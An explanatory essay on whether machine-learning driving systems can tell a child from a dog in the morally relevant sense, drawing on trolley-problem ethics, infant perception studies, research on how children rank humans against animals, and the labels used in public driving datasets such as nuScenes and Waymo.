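# Can machine learning systems acquire the cultural and biological experience needed to draw morally relevant distinctions?

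## What does it take to draw a morally relevant distinction?

A morally relevant distinction is a difference between two cases that justifies treating them differently. People draw such distinctions constantly, mostly without noticing. They step over a toy on the pavement but not over a person lying there, and they forgive a toddler for behaviour they would resent in a colleague. Whether a machine can do anything similar became a practical question once companies put cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive such a car make up a driving system. Much of the software is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how much it matters that a learned system has no body that can feel pain and had no childhood.

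### One street, four steps

A vehicle of this kind might be passing a row of parked cars when something small moves between two of them. A little further on, a man stands in the road directly ahead. The small thing could be a child, a dog or a plastic bag. The man could be the child's father, a workman holding up traffic, or someone who wants to get at the passenger.

A good response to this scene takes four steps. The system has to detect that something is there and classify it as, for example, a child, a dog or a bag. It then has to weigh that thing's safety against everything else at stake, including the passenger's comfort and the safety of whoever is driving behind. Finally, it has to act, by braking, steering, sounding the horn or carrying on. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) gives a similar list for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, but with prediction in place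 of weighing. Prediction is a large part of what classification is for, since a driver who knows that the small thing is a child also knows roughly what it might do next.

Each step can fail on its own, and the failures differ in kind. If a system never detects the child, it has not undervalued the child. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes this point about a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an oncoming truck, which was a safety failure and not evidence that the software made an ethical choice. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving test vehicle hit her as she walked her bicycle across the road. As LaCroix recounts, the software kept changing its label for her and made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The changing label was a classification failure, but it was people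 who failed to account for jaywalkers, and one can criticise them for that on moral grounds whatever one thinks about the software.

### Which differences count

Compare two pairs: a child and a dog, and a child in a red coat and a child in a blue one. A camera will often find the coats easier to tell apart. But the colour of a coat gives nobody a reason to brake later. It is a perceptual difference and no more. (A dark coat is harder to see at night, and a sensible driver allows for that. The allowance belongs to the detecting step. The child in the dark coat counts for just as much.)

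Philosophers commonly find out which differences matter morally by changing one thing in a case and keeping the rest fixed. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defines an act's morally relevant properties as those that make it permissible or impermissible, such as causing gratuitous harm. He then tests the claim that harm is the only such property that matters on the road. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated vehicle brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into him, he alone will die. If only the amount of harm mattered, the vehicle would have to hit him. Keeling thinks that braking is permissible, and most readers will probably agree, so something else must be relevant too. He suggests the difference between doing harm and allowing it. He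 also grants that real collisions involve further properties that such cases leave out, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes to its passengers.

The same method works outside driving. The philosopher Joshua May, whose work with Google DeepMind is described in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, points out that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether one tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Relevance also depends on the decision. A pedestrian's age matters when deciding how fast to drive past, but not when deciding whether to stop at a red light. The main factors in everyday traffic, and how they interact, are still unclear, according to *Morality on the road*, a study of low-stakes driving judgments.

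### Precaution and allocation

Drivers use the difference between a child and an adult in two ways. The first is precaution, which means slowing down more near children because they are unpredictable and easily hurt. The second is allocation, which means choosing whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable.

Germany's road traffic regulations, published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, contain a clear example of precaution. They require drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The duty falls on the driver for good reason, because slower traffic does not make children more careful. UDV's *Road safety education*, from the German insurers' accident research body, reports that children decide to cross more often when cars approach at 30 km/h than when they approach faster, and that both safe and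 risky decisions increase.

A little arithmetic shows where the moral content of precaution sits. In the textbook model of decisions under risk, which Keeling sets out, one lists the ways the world might turn out and scores each available action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *cr*(ωᵢ) · *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *cr*(ωᵢ) is the system's degree of belief that the world will turn out in way *i*, and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome if it does. Suppose the figure by the kerb will either step out or stay put. To use invented numbers, slowing down removes the danger but causes a delay that counts as a loss of 2. Hitting an adult at the present speed counts as a loss of 100, and an adult steps out one time in a hundred, so carrying on has an expected loss of 1. That is less than 2, so the vehicle carries on. A child steps out four times in a hundred, and the same impact injures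 a child more badly, which counts as a loss of 150. The expected loss is now 6, so the vehicle should slow.

A dog may be just as unpredictable as the child. If hitting it counts as a loss of 30, the expected loss is 1.2 and the vehicle carries on, but if it counts as 60, the expected loss is 2.4 and the vehicle slows. Traffic records could supply the probability of four in a hundred, but no sensor supplies the value for how bad it is to hit the dog.

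Precaution comes up on almost every drive, such as when a car passes a row of parked cars. Another example, from The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, is a crosswalk with poor visibility where it is hard to tell whether a pedestrian means to cross. Allocation arises only when braking cannot prevent a collision, there is more than one possible victim, and the car still has enough control to choose between them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling reports, thinks these conditions are unlikely to occur together, because a car slow enough for a meaningful choice is unlikely to face the dilemma, and one fast enough to face it is unlikely to have the control. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that a driving system makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, whereas a trolley case involves one choice with known results.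 So before a case of allocation arises, there have usually been many moments when slowing down would have prevented it.

Allocation has still received most of the attention, helped by the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that such cases fascinate people because a human driver would have very little control, while an automated vehicle might be able to distribute the harm. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismisses these scenarios as too contrived to guide engineering or policy. Keeling replies to this kind of objection that the ideal gas law is useful even though no ideal gases exist. Imagined dilemmas similarly isolate the properties that should carry weight, and a system needs those weights in ordinary traffic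 too. The arithmetic above supports him in the case of the dog. But most of the gap between the child and the adult came from the chance of stepping out, which a dilemma with known outcomes leaves out.

There is no clear border between the two uses either. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic as well, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid this. On the street described above, steering away from the parked cars gives the small figure more room but may leave the man with less, and braking hard moves some of the risk to the car behind.

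### What a system gets from training

Training data are the examples from which a system learns. For a driving system, they may be street images in which people have marked every pedestrian, or recordings of what human drivers did. The objective is a mathematical score of how well the system performs, such as the share of pedestrians it labels correctly or how closely its steering matches the human driver's. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve this score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the total of the rewards for the system's own past decisions. If the objective gives the same penalty for hitting a child as for hitting a dustbin, improving the score will never in itself teach the system to put avoiding the child first.

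Roff concludes that somebody has to specify what counts as right before the system can learn it, and that learning by trial and error takes many errors. She cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a small aircraft crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate. Developers can't teach a car about children through real collisions, so they rely on recordings and simulation.

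Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not in the training data. It typically fails when a system learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. In LaCroix's example, a classifier that has only ever seen red apples relies on redness and labels a green apple a pear. Similarly, if every pedestrian in the training data is on a crosswalk, a system may learn to identify pedestrians by the crosswalk. LaCroix also notes that crashes are rare, so a system sees few examples of them. Of the two uses of a distinction, this affects allocation more than precaution, because ordinary driving past schools and parked cars produces plenty of examples of precaution and almost none of allocation.

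### The sceptical argument

Many people find it obvious that a machine built like this could not tell a child from a dog in the morally relevant sense. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that an image labelled "cat" gives a machine no knowledge of what a real cat is. They say the machine works on symbols and numbers whose meaning comes from programmers and users, while people deliberating about ethics draw on history, lifelong education and reflection on what a good life is. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) add in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* that an automated vehicle has no moral character developed over a lifetime, and that inferring patterns from a dataset is different from understanding a situation.

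1. People draw morally relevant distinctions by means of bodily and cultural experience.
2. A learned system has no such experience. It has only training data and an objective.
3. Nothing a system can get from data and an objective will do the work that this experience does in people.
4. Therefore a learned system cannot draw morally relevant distinctions reliably.

Informal versions of the argument tend to skip the third line, but the conclusion does not follow without it. An ability that people acquire in one way might also be acquired in another. For example, people learn to multiply at school, but a pocket calculator can multiply because it was built to.

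All three premises need some evidence, though not equally. The claim about people is a psychological one. It is broadly plausible, but it must be more specific before it can support a conclusion, because experience may contribute a great deal to one step and little to another. Recognising the outline of a dog, for example, may take much less upbringing than knowing how much a dog's life should count. A driving system plainly lacks a body like ours and a childhood, but the word "only" needs checking, because the data are largely a record of what people did. People chose the images, wrote the labels, and slowed down outside schools because of what they had learned from their own bodies and parents. How much of that experience the data preserve is an open empirical question, and the third premise, which the argument depends on most, depends on the answer.

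One can hold that machines understand nothing and still expect them to treat a child differently from a dog. Evans and colleagues do not themselves conclude that vehicles must treat everyone alike. They imagine a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. It has no notion of age or sex, yet its behaviour discriminates, so its designers should constrain it. For cars, they propose that human experts identify the ethically relevant facts in a given setting and that the software then balance road users' claims to safety accordingly, perhaps always putting child pedestrians' safety ahead of the passenger's comfort.

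### Three standards for "can"

Whether such a machine would be drawing the distinction depends on the standard applied. The lowest standard is to match human behaviour in ordinary cases, which is more or less what a driving test measures. Sifakis argues that an AI should not be allowed on the road just because it passes the human test. Examiners assume that human candidates understand the world, sense what other drivers intend and can make ethical judgments when something unforeseen happens. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* agrees that people get the benefit of this assumption, "rightly or wrongly", and that automated vehicles probably should not.

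A stricter standard is to draw the distinction correctly in unfamiliar cases, such as a child in a dinosaur costume or a street in a city with other driving habits. Gibea and Uszkai describe a driver from Bucharest, where quick and pushy merging is normal, who arrives in Thessaloniki, sees the mopeds and eases off without anyone telling her to. A learned system would have to generalise to do the same, and Roff warns that there is no guarantee it will when something is completely new. Testing for this ability is also difficult, because examiners may not be able to rely on their usual assumption that a driver who copes with a hard situation will cope with an easier one of the same kind. Sifakis reports that AI driving agents in simulation may manage a complex intersection but fail at a simpler one.

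The most demanding standard is to act for the right reasons, which can mean at least two things. In the thinner sense, a system's output should change when a morally relevant feature changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. This is close to what May and his co-authors call moral competence, as opposed to moral performance, which is only producing acceptable outputs. The philosopher Peter Railton, in his account of ethical learning, thinks artificial systems could acquire this kind of responsiveness. *Discerning What Matters (2025)* recounts experiments from 2022 in which language models beat people on ethics datasets, but researchers could flip the models' verdicts by rewording a case without altering its moral content. Those models are long out of date, but rewording cases is still a good test of this responsiveness. UAB Reporter quotes May and his co-authors as saying that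 proof of competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. If they are right, anyone who cares about how systems handle unfamiliar cases should also care whether they act for the right reasons in this thin sense.

The thicker reading requires an agent who experiences the situation and feels the force of the reasons in it. Following other virtue ethicists, Gibea and Uszkai hold that a machine fails this condition however well it drives, and they settle for what they call "functional" practical wisdom. The sceptical argument is most secure under this reading, because no driving record could count against it. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict how often the vehicle will stop in time for the child. A sceptic who wants the word "reliably" in the conclusion has to defend the argument under one of the other standards, where evidence about what trained systems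 do can prove it wrong.

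## What do biology and culture contribute when people tell a child from an animal?

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that people use bodily and cultural experience to draw morally relevant distinctions. The distinction between a child and a dog is a good test of this claim because psychologists have studied how people respond to both, from the first minutes of life to old age. Their results suggest that biology does a good deal to make people notice children and dogs, but surprisingly little to make them give the child priority.

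### What newborns look at

In 1975 Goren and colleagues moved simple drawings past 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a schematic face than a scrambled face or a blank shape. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what very young animals can do without being taught, cites a similar result from Johnson and colleagues.

*Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes two mechanisms that Johnson and Morton proposed to explain this. The first, Conspec, is an inborn detector for the rough geometry of a face, and it directs the baby's gaze. The second, Conlearn, is in the cortex and learns to recognise faces from what the baby looks at. Rival accounts do not assume an inborn mechanism specific to faces. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns also prefer a plain top-heavy triangle,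 but by three months only the preference for faces remains, probably because babies have seen so many of them by then. In all these accounts, the inborn part is crude and experience quickly refines it.

The inborn preference for face-like patterns isn't specific to humans either. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises have it before they have ever seen a face. The pattern, two dark spots above a third, fits a dog's face about as well as a child's.

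The results for movement are similar. Researchers can film a walking animal so that only points of light on its joints are visible. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, showed such films to chicks that had hatched in darkness. The chicks approached dots that moved like a hen, but also dots that moved like a cat, a potential predator. *I like the way you move* reviews experiments in which Simion and colleagues later used the same method with human babies a few days old. The babies looked longer at biological motion than at other kinds, even though the dots came from a walking hen.

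The human evidence is mixed. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) got the opposite result when they showed four-day-old babies a single moving dot. They suggest the babies stared because the motion violated their expectations, which would still mean the babies could tell the two kinds of motion apart. But if long looks can indicate either attraction or surprise, looking times alone are weak evidence of what a baby prefers.

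Adults may keep a bias of this kind. *Early Attention to Animacy* describes an experiment by New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) in which adults saw a natural scene for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen, then the same scene with one thing missing. The sequence repeated until they spotted the change. They noticed missing people and animals faster and more often than missing objects. They showed no such advantage for vehicles, even though modern adults have far more practice watching cars than elephants. The researchers concluded that evolution had shaped attention to monitor animals.

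Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, dispute this. When they replaced the animals in the original photographs with objects in the same places, the advantage went to the objects, so much of it seems to have come from the surrounding scene. In the visual search experiments of *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, people found mammals faster than objects but found other animals no faster. That advantage would apply to the dog, though it looks more like a response to fur and four legs than to living things in general.

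Even taken at face value, all these biases make both people and animals stand out from the background. They help with detecting them and somewhat with classifying them, but they include no preference for one over the other.

### The pull of a baby's face

The response to infant features is a better candidate for an inborn moral impulse. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described a baby schema, a set of features that he thought automatically triggered care in adults. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* includes in this set a large head relative to the body, large eyes set low in the face, and round cheeks.

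Lorenz relied on visual inspection and measured nothing. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* describes how Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested the idea experimentally by altering the width of the face, the length of the forehead and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of infants. The 122 students who rated the pictures found the infants with exaggerated baby features cuter and felt more motivated to look after them. Wanting to look after something goes beyond noticing it, and is at least the beginning of giving its safety some weight.

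People also respond to the baby schema in animals. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* reports that children aged three to six looked longer at faces with more infant features and found them cuter, whether the faces were human, dog or cat. The baby schema may therefore help to explain why people feel protective towards the young, and so why they treat a toddler differently from an adult, but it doesn't explain why they brake harder for a toddler than for a puppy. Most of the research also uses close-up, front-on faces, whereas a driver often sees only a small figure from behind and has to infer that it is a child.

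### Do babies prefer helpers?

If babies judge others' behavior before anyone teaches them to, biology supplies some moral evaluation as well as attention. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) seemed to have found such early judgments. They showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants these last two shapes, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

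Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating this, so a large group of them, called ManyBabies 4, ran the hill study together using a common plan. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 567 of the more than 1,000 infants tested in 37 laboratories met the criteria for inclusion. Of those who saw the social version, 49% chose the helper, as would be expected if they had chosen at random. The collaboration concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or does not exist.

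These results come from one task, and infants may still evaluate others in a different setting. But the hill study was the most widely cited evidence of its kind, and a result from 567 babies outweighs one from 28. Even if the hill study's finding had held up, it would have been more relevant to telling a threat from a bystander than to telling a child from a dog.

### Seeing the difference and ranking it

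Children think of animals as different from people from an early age. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, interviewed 1,025 children and teenagers and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether these are like a human's. In 31 of the communities, a child of average age was most likely to answer that animals think differently from people. This pattern was present at age four and hardly changed up to 17. Answers about feelings varied more from place to place, and most children thought animals' feelings were at least partly like our own.

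None of these questions was about whose life matters more, and someone who believes that a dog's mind is quite unlike a person's could still rescue the dog.

Many children would save several dogs over one human. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine which of two sinking boats they would save. In some cases, one boat carried a single human and the other carried 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs. In others, one boat carried a single dog and the other carried several humans. Another set of cases used pigs instead of dogs. The children could also say they couldn't decide, and 222 adults answered the same questions online.

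When it was one human against one dog, 35% of the children saved the human, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among the adults, 85% saved the human. When it was one human against 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, whereas 61% of the adults saved the human. (Wilks and Caviola write in their abstract that "almost all" adults did so, which their own figure for dogs does not support.)

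To combine the answers, Wilks and Caviola gave each dilemma a weight of log₂(2*x*), where *x* is the size of the larger group. The weight is 1 for one against one, 2 for one against two, about 4.3 for one against ten and about 7.6 for one against a hundred. Participants gain the weight by saving one human instead of an equal or larger number of dogs, and lose it by saving one dog instead of an equal or larger number of humans. Someone who always puts humans first scores 14.96. Someone who always saves the larger group and can't choose between one human and one dog scores 0. The adults averaged 9.89 and the children 0.24, which is not significantly different from zero. With pigs instead of dogs, adults averaged 12.3 and children 4.58.

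So on average, the children valued a dog about as much as a person. But they disagreed widely, and the average was near zero partly because children who favoured dogs cancelled out children who favoured humans.

The pattern held when the researchers left out children who had saved ten plates over one human, so a simple liking for big numbers probably doesn't explain it. Wilks and Caviola ran a second study in case the children had been reporting whom they liked rather than whom they thought it right to save. They asked 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do. The children's average for dogs rose only to 1.74, against 10.66 for the adults. The two groups gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much each can suffer, so a lower opinion of the animals' minds doesn't explain why adults rank them lower.

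The calculation in the previous section used an invented value for how bad it is to hit a dog. If a designer took that value from these children, hitting a dog would be as bad as hitting an adult, a loss of 100. With a 4% chance that the dog steps out, carrying on would have an expected loss of 4, so the vehicle would slow down. Most adults would choose a lower value for the dog, which raises the question of where they got it.

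### How far the ranking is learned

The gap between children and adults isn't peculiar to one American experiment. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in Poland with 170 children and 178 adults, using Lego figures on a toy railway. Participants had to decide which track a runaway train should take. These are the shares who saved the human when it was one against one:

| The animal | Children | Adults |
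|---|---|---|
| Dog, United States (Wilks and Caviola) | 35% | 85% |
| Pig, United States (Wilks and Caviola) | 57% | 93% |
| Dog, Poland (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues) | 58% | 83% |
| Chimpanzee, Poland (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues) | 72% | 89% |

Polish children seem more inclined than American children to save the human, but the two groups are hard to compare directly because many American children answered that they couldn't decide, and only one Polish child ever did. Polish adults were slightly more willing to sacrifice a chimpanzee than a dog, even though chimpanzees are much more closely related to us and the adults rated them as more intelligent. Living with dogs predicts this difference, which kinship and intelligence don't predict.

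Adults give more weight than children to being human as such, even when the person and the animal are equally intelligent. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated species from intelligence with a story about magical snow that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All could feel pain equally. Participants in the United States and Spain chose between saving a person and saving a monkey of the same intelligence, and the researchers scored each answer from −1 for the person to +1 for the monkey. When both were clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14, while Spanish adults averaged −0.60 and Spanish children −0.18. The difference between the age groups was no longer significant when Spanish participants weighed one person against five monkeys, and the researchers can't readily explain why.

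Wilks and Caviola conclude that the strong adult ranking is probably something people pick up from society. The fact that it comes late doesn't prove this, since beards also come late and nobody learns to grow one. Evidence that the ranking varies with how people live is more persuasive. In the first American study, children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26 on the scale for dogs, slightly favouring the animal, while other children averaged 2.40. (The second, smaller study found a similar gap, but it fell short of statistical significance.)

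Diet matters as well, at least later on. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 Germans aged 8 to 74. Among the youngest, meat-eaters judged eating meat about as harshly as those who didn't eat it. From about the age of ten, meat-eaters were more likely to call it acceptable than not. Agreement with statements such as "Animals are worth less than humans" rose fastest at around 17, though that age could be anywhere from 13 to 22. Nearly all of the rise came from meat-eaters, while agreement among vegetarians and vegans stayed low at every age. The survey shows that growing up is not enough to make people rank humans above animals, but it can't show that eating meat causes them to, because it questioned each person only once and some vegetarians and vegans presumably gave up meat because of their views.

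The case for learning has two weak points. The first is that adults across the world largely agree. Wilks and Caviola note that in the Moral Machine experiment, the preference for sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest worldwide. An inborn tendency could explain this, but so could the fact that nearly every society eats animals and puts them to work. The second is that the ranking studies tested a narrow range of children. All the samples are Western, and the American and Polish children came mainly from cities, so nobody knows how a child from a herding family would answer the question about the boats. City children see pigs in picture books long before they see them in a slaughterhouse, and their high regard for animals may be as much a product of culture as their parents' lower regard.

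A mild preference for humans could still be inborn, although the evidence is mixed. American children put humans somewhat ahead of pigs, and Polish children put them ahead of dogs and chimpanzees. But American children who chose between a person and a monkey showed no clear preference for the person, even when the person was cleverer. Either way, the large gap adults see between a person and a dog is more likely learned than not, and this is the part of the preference that matters most when a driver chooses how hard to brake.

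### Diamond and Singer on where the difference comes from

People may learn the ranking, but the philosopher Cora Diamond thinks they do so before finding out what humans have that dogs lack, not as a result of it.

Diamond's *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) responds to an argument she finds in the philosophers Peter Singer and Tom Regan. People justify killing animals for food by saying that animals aren't rational, yet nobody thinks we may eat humans whose brain damage is so severe that they will never speak or reason. On this argument, we are therefore failing to treat like cases alike. Singer calls the underlying preference speciesism, by analogy with racism.

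Diamond objects that the argument overlooks how odd it would be to eat a person at all. We don't eat our dead, even a healthy person killed by lightning. Eating the body would cause no suffering and cut no life short, so neither suffering nor a shortened life can be the reason. She thinks the reason is that a person is not something to eat, and that anyone who has the concept of a person already knows this. Similarly, we give a pet dog a name, let it into the house and talk to it, and a family that would happily eat it doesn't have a pet in the ordinary sense.

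On this view, we make the difference between humans and animals through our practices, rather than discovering it and then using it to justify them. People give each other names and treat birth and death as serious occasions without first checking that humans have the right capacities. Children learn what a human being is by taking part in such practices, such as "sitting at a table where WE eat THEM".

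Some of the psychology fits this well. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* cites a British study in which children aged 9 to 11 were more likely than adults to class farm animals as pets and not as food. They had not yet sorted animals the way their society does, and they also thought that people should treat pigs better. But the German survey also poses a difficulty for Diamond, because its youngest meat-eaters had been eating meat for years and still condemned it. Taking part in a practice doesn't seem to teach people the ranking until they understand what they are taking part in.

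Singer has a strong reply. Societies have also shared practices that treated slaves or foreigners as a lower sort of being, and sharing those practices did not make them right. He thinks what matters is what a creature can undergo, so equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species. He can still say that a child's death is usually worse than a dog's, but only because a child typically looks forward to a future and makes plans for it, not because the child is human.

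Ordinary judgments partly fit both Singer's and Diamond's accounts. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans more protection even when the animal has greater mental capacities and the human can no longer suffer. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* finds that people give extra weight to being human when they judge killing, but give the most weight to the capacity to suffer when they judge suffering. Diamond's account therefore better describes how people think about death on the road. This doesn't refute Singer, whose claim is about how people ought to think. Diamond also thinks existing practices can be criticized. She makes her own case for animals by describing them as our fellow creatures, which extends a human practice to them instead of measuring their capacities.

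Although Singer offers a list of features that count, his approach is harder to build into a driving system than Diamond's, which gives most weight to being human. A camera can't see how much a creature is able to suffer or whether it has plans, but humans are much easier to label in a photograph. A designer could attach a high value to that label without the system ever having named or buried anyone. The system would then have the result of the practice, but it couldn't revise that result on its own or extend it to cases the label doesn't cover.

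### What a machine would have to replace

A system that has had no childhood needs some substitute for each of the following:

- Early attentional biases. They turn a baby towards faces, moving animals and perhaps infant features before it knows what any of them are, and so they influence what it learns about first. For a learned system, the people who choose and label the training data have to do this job.
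- Years of interaction with people and animals. This is how a child finds out what toddlers and dogs are likely to do next and how easily they get hurt. It also forms attachments, which can raise the value a person puts on a dog. Recordings may convey the behaviour, but whether they can convey the attachment is much less clear.
- Participation in practices such as naming, burying and eating. Adults seem to get much of their ranking from these, and nobody has to write it down for them. A driving system takes no part in any of them, so it would have to get the ranking from the traces that the practices leave in what people write and do, or from a value that somebody sets by hand.

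## How does a trained driving system come to treat a child differently from a dog?

A driving system can prioritize a child over a dog only if something between its sensors and its brakes encodes that ranking. An engineer may have set it as a number, or the system may have learned it from recordings of human drivers. The ranking may also be missing without anyone noticing, because a car that stops for everything in its path usually behaves much like one that puts children first.

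### From sensor to brake

In the traditional design, separate programs process the small figure between the parked cars one after another. Cameras supply images, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies a cloud of points. A detector uses these to draw a box around the figure and give a probability for each class it has learned, such as 90% for "pedestrian". A tracker links the boxes over time to calculate the figure's speed and direction. A prediction program then estimates where the figure could be over the next few seconds. Finally, a planner compares several ways of driving on, adds up penalties for each one's expected collisions, delay and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest total.

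A driving system can treat a child and a dog differently at three points in this chain: it can give them different labels, predict different movements, or assign different penalties to hitting them. It can predict different movements even when the labels are the same. A toddler's bounding box is short, and a network trained on many recorded tracks may learn that short boxes change direction suddenly. But the prediction covers only where the figure will be, so the system needs the collision penalty to represent how bad it would be to hit it.

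Many newer systems replace the chain with a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the industry as increasingly moving to these end-to-end designs. These networks may contain no label or penalty that an engineer could look up. Any difference in how the car treats the child and the dog then has to come from the human driving the network copied or the rewards it received in later training.

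### What the labels distinguish

nuScenes, one of the most widely used public driving datasets, does have separate labels for children and animals. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, in which annotators sorted objects into 23 classes. The classes include adult, child, construction worker, police officer and animal.

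The child and animal classes are tiny. Caesar and colleagues report 1.4 million boxes in total but show the split by class only as a chart. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the project's figures, lists 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children and 787 for animals, or about a hundred adult boxes for every child box. (The card's classes add up to only 1.17 million boxes, probably because it leaves out the test scenes.) The dataset contains even fewer individual children and animals than boxes, because annotators marked each object twice a second, so one child who stays in view for a whole scene accounts for about 40 boxes. The team also picked scenes partly because they contained rare things such as animals, which probably raised the animal count.

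Most researchers never use the finer labels. For the official detection contest, Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian", and animals became "void", so finding a dog doesn't improve a detector's score. *SalienDet* (2023), which uses a companion set of images, also leaves animals out as too rare. Dropping rare classes makes statistical sense, since 787 animal boxes are too few to compare detectors well. But a team could win the contest with a detector that ignores dogs and can't tell a child from an adult.

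The Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, began with even fewer distinctions. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, report 6.1 million lidar boxes for vehicles, 3.2 million for signs, 2.8 million for pedestrians and 67,000 for cyclists. The pedestrians must include children, but the labels don't distinguish them from adults. Waymo has since outlined objects from 28 categories in 100,000 camera images, according to its documentation page *Perception*. The categories include "ground animal" and "bird", but pedestrians of all ages still share one category.

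Two other datasets fall in between. *Argoverse* (2019) has one class for pedestrians and another for four-legged animals, mainly dogs and cats. Its stroller class is the closest it comes to labelling children. Honda's H3D also has classes for animals and pedestrians, according to the review *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019).

| Dataset | Labels for people on foot | Labels for animals |
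|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, full labels | adult, child, construction worker, police officer | animal |
| nuScenes, detection contest | pedestrian | none |
| Waymo Open Dataset, boxes | pedestrian | none |
| Waymo Open Dataset, camera outlines | pedestrian | ground animal, bird |
| Argoverse | pedestrian | animal |
| H3D | pedestrian | animals |

So public labels can usually teach a system to tell a person from a dog, but only the full nuScenes labels can teach it to tell a child from an adult, the distinction that calls for extra precaution. Companies also train on private data, and their labels may well include children. A network can also respond to a difference that isn't labeled if something else in its training rewards it for doing so.

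The nuScenes images also lack the faces that draw a baby's attention, because the team blurred them for privacy. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team set the software to blur too much rather than too little. A detector trained on these images has to recognise a child by size, proportions, gait and clothes. The blurring may matter little in practice, because the cameras' resolution was too low to show most faces clearly, and a driver often can't see a child's face either.

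A second omission may matter more. Fong and colleagues discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. A child completely hidden behind a van therefore has no label until the sensors detect some part of her. An experienced driver slows down for the van because of what might be behind it, and a system can't learn to do that from boxes around visible things alone.

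### A label without a cost

Suppose the detector has found the small figure but can't settle whether it is a child or a dog. Let *p* be the probability that it is a child and *q* the chance that the car will hit it without braking hard. *H* is the harm of hitting a child, *h* the harm of hitting a dog, and *B* the cost of braking hard, including the risk that the car behind will run into this one. Then the car should brake hard when

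*q*[*pH* + (1 − *p*)*h*] > *B*

All the numbers that follow are invented, and they are on a different scale from those in the earlier example. Let *q* = 0.5, *H* = 1000, *h* = 4 and *B* = 5. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*B*/*q* − *h*)/(*H* − *h*) = (10 − 4)/(1000 − 4) ≈ 0.006

The car brakes if there is at least a 0.6% chance that the figure is a child, even when the figure is more than 99% likely to be a dog.

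If *h* is raised to 20, driving on towards something that is certainly a dog has an expected cost of 0.5 × 20 = 10. This is more than 5, so the car brakes for every dog and no longer has to distinguish children from dogs. The switch happens once *h* passes 10. If *H* and *h* are both 4, driving on has an expected cost of 2 whatever the figure is, and the car brakes for neither. Even a perfect detector would make no difference here, because *p* drops out of the formula whenever *H* equals *h*. The car treats children and dogs differently only if somebody, or some part of the training, has given them different costs.

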